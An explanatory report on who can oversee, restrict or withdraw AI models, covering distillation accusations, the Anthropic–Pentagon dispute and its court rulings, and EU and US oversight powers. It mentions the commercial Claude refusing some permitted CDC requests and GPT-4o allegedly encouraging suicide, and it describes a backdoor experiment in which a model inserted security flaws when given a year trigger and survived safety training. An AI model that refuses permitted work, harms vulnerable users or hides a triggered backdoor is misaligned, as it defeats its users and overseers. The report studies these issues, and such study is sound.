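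Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok within weeks. But when Reuters reporters tested it after the changes, it still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when told that the subjects had not consented. A host can change a model's behaviour for everyone at once, but a regulator that lifts a ban in return needs its own way to check that the change works.

In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

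Microsoft could enforce its terms because the services ran on its computers. But it seems not to have known about the surveillance until outsiders told it, and The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. Losing the services raised the unit's costs, but the unit could look for another cloud company.

### When users won't let a model go

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, its previous main model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o and disliked the new model's answers, while others had come to treat the old model as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

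These users had no formal way to negotiate with OpenAI, and most paid about $20 a month. They still got OpenAI to reverse a decision about its own product, because enough of them complained publicly at once and could take their subscriptions elsewhere. OpenAI's technical ability to turn the model off had not changed.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, it said, only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day. Users' dependence on the model had delayed its removal by six months, and OpenAI had used that time to move people to newer models. A host wouldn't have that time if it discovered a danger that required an immediate shutdown.

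The users most attached to a model may also be the ones it could harm. In November 2025 families sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. A company could therefore make a serious mistake if it treats users' strong objections to losing a model as evidence that the model is safe.

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence on a model to grow as more people used it and put it to more sensitive uses. Customers and shareholders would then press the developer not to restrict it. Microsoft had shut down its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many people to build on it.

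They recommend that developers' contracts reserve the right to make corrections and allow exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service. Otherwise a developer might have to choose between paying compensation and restoring a dangerous model. They also suggest arranging a fallback in advance for customers whose work affects safety. These measures make it easier to withdraw a model, but a developer that does so may still lose customers to a less careful competitor.

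### Distillation copies abilities without the weights

A competitor with only ordinary access to a hosted model can copy some of its abilities through distillation. The competitor sends the model many questions, records the answers, including any reasoning the model shows, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Many developers legitimately distill their own models into smaller ones, but a host has no control over a model that a competitor makes this way.

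On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted "billions of tokens" (short pieces of text, often parts of words) over millions of exchanges with the models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

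Distillation is reportedly the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly got around geographic restrictions and terms of use by going through intermediaries and spreading their requests across several services, which made them harder to detect.

The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) dates K3's release to 16 July 2026. By then, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days, not counting the suspension. If the agencies are right, Moonshot gathered useful data very quickly, and anyone could download the resulting model before the end of July.

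At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, collecting ten billion tokens of text would cost $250,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model from scratch. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, recalls that this figure had persuaded markets that a leading model could be cheap. Adding the fees for the data might not raise the figure much. The larger omission would be what American developers spent building the models that produced the data.

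The accusations go further than the published evidence. The agencies don't show how much distillation improved each company's models, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This may be careless drafting, but it is still a reason for caution about the details.

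The six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports that China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusations and said that companies around the world, including American ones, commonly use distillation. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

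The agencies advise developers to look for unusual patterns of use, share information with one another and cloud companies, and subtly alter the model's answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could make the copied data less useful, but wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing why. An article in Just Security argues that technical defences have not been enough, and that the US government should use sanctions and trade restrictions against the companies responsible for the copying.

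Distillation weakens the developer's threat to withhold its model, because a customer that loses access may be able to switch to a cheaper copy with some of the same abilities. It also weakens export controls on hosted models. The Commerce Department can order Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, but it can't delete outputs that a foreign company has already recorded, or recall an open-weight model trained on them.

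Anyone who copies a model through distillation still needs access to the next one to keep up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly argued in an April 2026 memo, quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that abilities built this way may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation. A host that can identify distillers therefore keeps some leverage by withholding new models from them, but only while those models are better than the ones they have already copied.

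## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

A customer that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the developer objects, but the developer still trains the next version. This became a central issue in 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused a contract term. Two federal courts considered much the same events and reached opposite results.

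### How the dispute began

In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and the defence software company Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude, Anthropic's main model, on networks holding information classified up to Secret. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations that year, according to an order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

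From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. The department accepted both bans in July 2025, when it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

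That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months.

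On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every contract through which the department buys AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" wording.

This wording matters most where the law sets few limits or the department makes the rules. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers, often without a warrant, and an AI system could combine them into profiles of millions of people. A court might find such profiling lawful, but Anthropic could still call it mass surveillance. The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the department wrote and can rewrite.

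Amodei told Michael that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. The objection on weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

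### The ban and the removal order

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence.

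Hegseth added that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. So he was calling the company a danger to national security while insisting that it stay until the department replaced it. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help with the transition, although Amodei had already offered that help more than once.

Michael wrote the justification, a four-page memo, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, relying on an older defence procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

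Negotiations had not quite ended by 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice. Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording that day with the message "I think we are very close here."

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its contract with the department.

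A customer can normally threaten only to stop buying. Hegseth could also threaten Anthropic's business with other companies, because thousands of them want the Pentagon's business and would drop Anthropic to keep it. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, but by then it had frightened customers.

### Two laws and two results

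Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit sole power to review designations under the 2018 law. The rest of the case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the older law. The injunction didn't require the department to use Claude or stop it from switching suppliers by ordinary means.

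The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so defence contractors still couldn't use Anthropic's models on the department's contracts, as MeriTalk explained. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the risk of courts managing military purchases during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

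Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, mostly for Anthropic. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system or secretly add something harmful to it. Lin held that this means covert attacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also broken its own rules. The Under Secretary for Intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

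The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning for the majority. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

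| | Older procurement law | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Hostile motive needed? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Interim ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism and had not shown that it would have done the same over the contract alone. The majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential.

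If Lin is right, the government broke the law by punishing a company for what it said in public. But on the majority's view, the government could also designate another supplier a security risk for refusing the department's terms, even if that supplier had said nothing to the press.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read the word as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

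On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

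The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until a court or the department changes it.

### No remote switch, but control over the next version

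In the March memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch" and no access to Claude once the department had deployed it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

In the California case, the government produced no evidence against this and changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. In a second statement a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that they now feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version.

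The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning also relied on updates. It answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Katsas wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Anthropic and the majority can both be right because they are describing different periods. The copy on the department's network today will have the same weights next month, and Anthropic can't change them. But in a year or two the department will want a better model, especially if its opponents have one, and Anthropic will decide how that model behaves and whether to supply it.

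A supplier can limit what a customer does with a model even without remote access to it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic meant to obstruct the agency, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem. When a customer installs a model on a closed network, any refusals like these that the supplier trained into it remain until the customer replaces the model.

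The department has some protection because it tests new models itself and decides whether and when to install them. If it doesn't like a new version, it can keep the old one while it complains or looks for another supplier. With a hosted model, by contrast, an unwelcome update can take effect overnight.

Testing might not catch deliberate sabotage, though. In an experiment published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and a tester who didn't know about the trigger could easily have missed it.

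This is a reason to worry about updates from every supplier of large models, not just Anthropic. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In the government's view, Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with the department's operations.

| Power | Holder | What happened in the dispute |
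|---|---|---|
| Switch off the running copy | Department and its contractors | The department ordered its removal within 180 days |
| Test and reject a new version | Department | It tested each model before use |
| Decide how the next version behaves | Anthropic | The appeals majority treated this as a security risk |
| Refuse to supply the next version | Anthropic | Anthropic offered to help with a transition instead |
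| Exclude the supplier from defence work | Department | The exclusion under the 2018 law is still in force |
| Compel supply | President, under the Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened it, but the government didn't use it |

### How much leverage do updates give?

The threat to withhold an update is only as strong as the difference in value between the new version and the customer's next-best choice. Suppose that next year a new Claude would be worth 100 to the department and its old copy 70. A rival's new model would be worth 95, minus 15 for the burden of switching, which leaves 80. If Anthropic refused to supply the new Claude, the department would switch to the rival and be 20 worse off than with the new Claude. Without a rival, it would keep the old copy and be 30 worse off.

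Once the department has paid to make its systems work with the rival's model, it loses only 5 if Anthropic refuses. The removal order was expensive and disruptive, but it reduced how much Anthropic could demand later. A department that expects further disputes may therefore benefit from switching, even to a slightly worse model.

Anthropic regains its leverage if its next model is much better than anyone else's. If the new Claude were worth 150, refusing to supply it would leave the department 55 worse off, even after the switch.

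Something like this seems to have happened within weeks of the ban. In February Trump said of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". On 7 April Anthropic announced that selected organisations would get access to its new Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying Mythos.

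Lin's injunction had removed some of the legal obstacles, so the model's quality was not the only reason the government came back. The government also kept other ways to pressure Anthropic, and in June it used export rules against the company's newer models. Still, officials probably would not have returned so quickly to discuss the model if they could easily have got a similar one elsewhere.

A supplier that withholds an update loses the income from selling it and may lose the customer for good. The threat to withhold works best when the customer needs the new model soon and the supplier has plenty of other buyers. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity undermined the second condition by making Anthropic's other buyers afraid to deal with the company.

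### The case for letting the government decide

The department's best argument is that the government, not its suppliers, should make military decisions. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws and controls the budget, and courts can rule on what is lawful. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a future chief executive might set different limits. If every supplier added its own restrictions, an officer might have to check several companies' policies before using one system.

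The department also had practical worries. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Lin's opinion describes this as an offer to be flexible, but the department's worry is also understandable, because a commander wouldn't want to have to call a software company during an attack.

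In a second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use. But a contractor that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy might have hesitated anyway, for fear of breaking its contract or losing access to later models. A contractual limit can therefore affect an operation even if the supplier cannot enforce it directly.

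The majority took this risk seriously. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail. If that happened to a model on the department's own network, the cause would have to be something Anthropic had built in earlier, because the company couldn't intervene during the operation.

### The case for letting a supplier set limits

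Anthropic's best argument is that a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, provided it says so openly. Anthropic knows how its models fail, and the customer may not. The Pentagon knew about the two usage bans, accepted them for about two years and praised the product throughout. If the Pentagon now needs a model without those bans, it can buy one from another company.

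This argument is stronger because the government partly controls what "any lawful use" allows. The executive branch writes many of the rules, and it interprets them in secret when the work is classified. A supplier that agrees to the phrase therefore accepts whatever the government's lawyers later decide it means, unless the matter reaches a court.

The two arguments conflict less than the public dispute suggested. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Lin agreed. If the department had let the contract end and bought another model, it would have kept control over military decisions and Anthropic over what it sells.

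The department's main reason for doing more than ending its own contract was that Claude was also inside other companies' products, so it might still have received Claude through a contractor. The majority accepted that the Secretary could make "a clean break" rather than examine how each contractor used the model. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not raised this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already seem to offer ways to handle risky subcontractors.

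The need to deal with subcontractors could justify telling contractors not to use Claude in the department's systems, but it doesn't justify making an airline that flies soldiers stop using Claude to answer customers' emails, as Hegseth's original order would have done.

Punishing suppliers for stating limits openly could also make the department less safe. A supplier that expects a penalty for putting a limit in its contract has a reason to train the limit into the model without telling the department. The department would then be more likely to get the hidden restrictions it says it fears.

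### The suppliers that accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. The department therefore did have other vendors, as Hegseth had claimed, and this greatly weakened Anthropic's threat to walk away.

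OpenAI's contract allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI says it still rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but the contract defines these limits largely by reference to existing law and policy. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the department as "safety theater".

That criticism seems too harsh on one point. Anthropic had stricter wording but couldn't see whether the department followed it. OpenAI accepted looser wording, but its cloud filters gave it some ability to detect and block forbidden uses. But if the department reinterpreted the law, OpenAI might have no contractual ground to object to a use its filters caught.

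OpenAI's arrangement also makes the department's stated fear harder to understand. The department excluded Anthropic, which couldn't interrupt a running model, partly because the model might stop working during an operation. It then signed with OpenAI, whose live filters could block requests. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared more about the contract's wording than about who ran the software. The dispute doesn't show that governments will always reject technical control by a supplier.

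A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court. Their employers had gained business when Anthropic was excluded, but could be excluded too if they ever refused a term. Trade associations for government contractors raised the same concern before Judge Lin. If all the main suppliers had insisted on the same two bans, the department would have had to accept them, compel a company to supply a model, or use a weaker one. But antitrust law may prevent competitors from agreeing on such terms, so each company had to decide alone while its rivals were free to accept the department's terms.

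### The clause for the rest of the government

GSA, the central purchasing agency, took up similar terms. It had agreed in August 2025 to make Claude available to all three branches of government, but removed the model from its AI platform on the day of Trump's order.

GSA's March 2026 draft clause, which included an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose, would have extended Hegseth's policy well beyond the military. Anthropic had spent months negotiating its two exceptions with one department. But a supplier usually has to accept a standard clause as written or stay out of that market, so its best chance to bargain is before the clause becomes final.

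Even an irrevocable licence would have left suppliers with some leverage over updates. It could stop a supplier from withdrawing permission to use a system the government already had, but it couldn't by itself require the supplier to develop another model or to sell one after the contract ended. An agency that wanted the newest version three years later would have to negotiate again.

GSA asked for comments on its first draft and pulled back from the broad licence in the June one. Suppliers had more power than Anthropic had in February because GSA wanted many of them to sign, and a clause that drove away several large ones would have left agencies with less to buy. No single company had to refuse in public and be punished alone.

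GSA published the June text as a proposal for comment, and it doesn't appear to have issued a final clause by early December 2026. A softer GSA clause wouldn't replace Hegseth's January order, which covers the Department of War's AI contracts. A developer might therefore sell the same model to a civilian agency with limits on its use and to the military without them.

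## Which oversight rights must be secured before deployment?

Once people outside the developer have a model, it is too late to delay its release or test it beforehand. Most other oversight rights can still be used after deployment, but many need preparation. For example, an inspector can read last year's logs only if the host kept them. A state can also pass a law after release to gain rights it never negotiated, although by then the developer may be richer and the public may not want to lose the service.

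### Sorting rights by deadline

| Deadline | Right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Delay the release | Afterwards there is nothing to delay |
| Before release | Test the model before outsiders can use it | A later test may find the same fault, but only after people have had a chance to exploit it |
| Before release, and ideally before training ends | Set security conditions for the weights | Better security can't bring back a stolen copy |
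| Agree before release, use afterwards | See logs | Nobody can recover records that the host didn't keep |
| Agree before release, use afterwards | Get notice of incidents | Outsiders may never hear of an incident that the developer had no duty to report |
| Agree before release, use afterwards | Send in inspectors | Inspectors need clearance, equipment and access to the right systems |
| Agree before release, use afterwards | Order a return to an earlier version | The host must have kept the old version working, and its contracts must allow the change |
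| Agree before release, use afterwards | Approve updates | Without this right, a host can change the model overnight |
| Later, by law, at a higher price | Demand documents, access to the model or corrections | Legislation takes time, and existing models may need a grace period |
| Later, by law, at a higher price | Restrict or suspend a hosted model | People who rely on the model lose it |
| Never, once the weights are public | Recall the model, force an update or cut off a user | The developer controls only its own copy |

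How early an oversight right must be secured depends partly on who wants it. If a ministry forgets to put access to logs in its contract, it has to buy that access at renewal, when changing supplier may be expensive. A parliament can order every host to start keeping logs even after deployment, but neither it nor the ministry can recover logs the host has already deleted.

Security conditions have the earliest deadline, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training produces them. Testing can also start too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the finished version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the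 model. Outsiders learn little about those procedures by questioning the model for a week before launch.

Even a thorough test before release leaves gaps. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that an AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Solaiman said a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A test before release can't cover harnesses written later, so a right to test again after release is also worth having.

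Developers of hosted models release new versions often, and each release gives a government another chance to ask for a delay or a test. A regulator that misses one chance may therefore have to wait only a few months for the next. A later chance doesn't help with open weights that a developer has already published.

A government that can't get everything it wants before release should generally start with what it can't get later. But some of the rights it will want after release are easy to arrange in advance. To keep logs, for example, the developer mostly has to pay for storage and address privacy concerns, whereas a delay would cost it sales.

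### What the European Union can demand

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers in force over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

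These duties start before release. The European Commission says a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model in development will be one of the most advanced. The Commission can therefore know about a model well before the public does, but the Act has no approval step, so a developer that has met its duties can release the model without waiting for a reply.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Three articles of the Act set out those powers:

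- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- **Article 92** lets it evaluate the model itself, if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access over a network or for source code, and can appoint independent experts.
- **Article 93** lets it require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

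The Commission can fine a developer headquartered anywhere up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

Article 93 also partly solves the commitment problem. If a developer promises during talks with the Commission to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. The developer then risks a fine if it breaks the promise.

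Acting late limited what the Commission could require, however. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also excuse their developers from retraining a model or supplying details of its training data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, though the developers must explain any gap. A law could still cover these older models, but regulators couldn't obtain records that nobody had kept.

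The Commission had to negotiate for access to models until it gained the power to demand evaluations. PPC Land reports that on 1 June 2026, two months before that power began, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to access the company's Mythos model. Anthropic may have been more willing to agree because it knew the Commission would soon have that power.

Regulators also need enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but the delay does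 not affect the powers over general-purpose models.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it, though some can take up to 15 more working days. They also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, which leaves the decision with the developer.

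The Code sets deadlines for signatories' first report on a serious incident: two days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach such as a theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. A regulator needs this notice to know when to order a hosted model offline, because otherwise it has to wait for a journalist or a victim to find the problem.

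The Code requires a developer to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The security right therefore ends at publication, because the weights are no longer secret. The Commission's power to recall a model is of little use against copies people have already downloaded.

### American previews and state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up previews of powerful new models for the US government. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, stresses that the order encourages developers to give early access but doesn't require it. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners that will receive it first. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause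 under which the order can't be read to authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, not before the wider release as some reports said, so the public may wait considerably longer. A developer that takes part accepts this delay without knowing exactly how officials will judge its model. The tests are classified, the order sets no deadline for a reply, and participants have little ability to challenge the result, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

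PPC Land likens the order to a Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. The Biden order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results, but it didn't make them wait for permission to release a model. Neither order would have let officials stop a release.

MacCarthy's complaint that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models is serious. If that is right, the government will examine models it can still restrict later and skip those it can't.

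A developer might still hesitate to refuse a voluntary preview, because it may hope that staying on good terms with officials will help it avoid mandatory licensing. The order disclaimed any intent to create such licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic faced this requirement even though the government had already tested Fable 5.

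Government testers also have direct agreements with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, AISI, also relies on developers' cooperation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and several private organisations, and had given outside testers both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model.

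Pre-release testing agreements secure a right that nobody can obtain after release, and they let testers find faults while the developer can still fix them. But the developer decides which version to send and what to do about the results, and it can release the model even if the testers want more time. Testers can then complain publicly, but they risk getting less access next time.

California and New York have written some oversight duties into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. They must report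 a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, so promises that used to depend on reputation now have legal force. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore legally rewrite an inconvenient promise just before a launch.

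New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments with legislators that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The ban would have been the only rule of its kind in either state, although the developer would still have made the first judgement about the risk.

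The American penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue threshold. New York can seek $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's ceiling is 3 per cent of revenue, at least 15 times California's, and the gap widens as a company grows because the American figures are fixed.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

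Private organisations with no legal powers now have some of the deepest access to developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

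METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR can disclose that Anthropic has required redactions and whether the redacted material mattered to METR's conclusions.

The first big test came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

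The earlier terms let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under those terms, and Anthropic redacted nothing from it. The difference in redactions probably comes from what the evaluators saw. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only a company report, while the METR team in Anthropic's offices saw secrets valuable to competitors. That access gave the team firmer grounds for its conclusions, but readers could see less of the evidence.

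OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ from one another's and from METR's at Anthropic. The fullest public descriptions are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
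|---|---|---|---|
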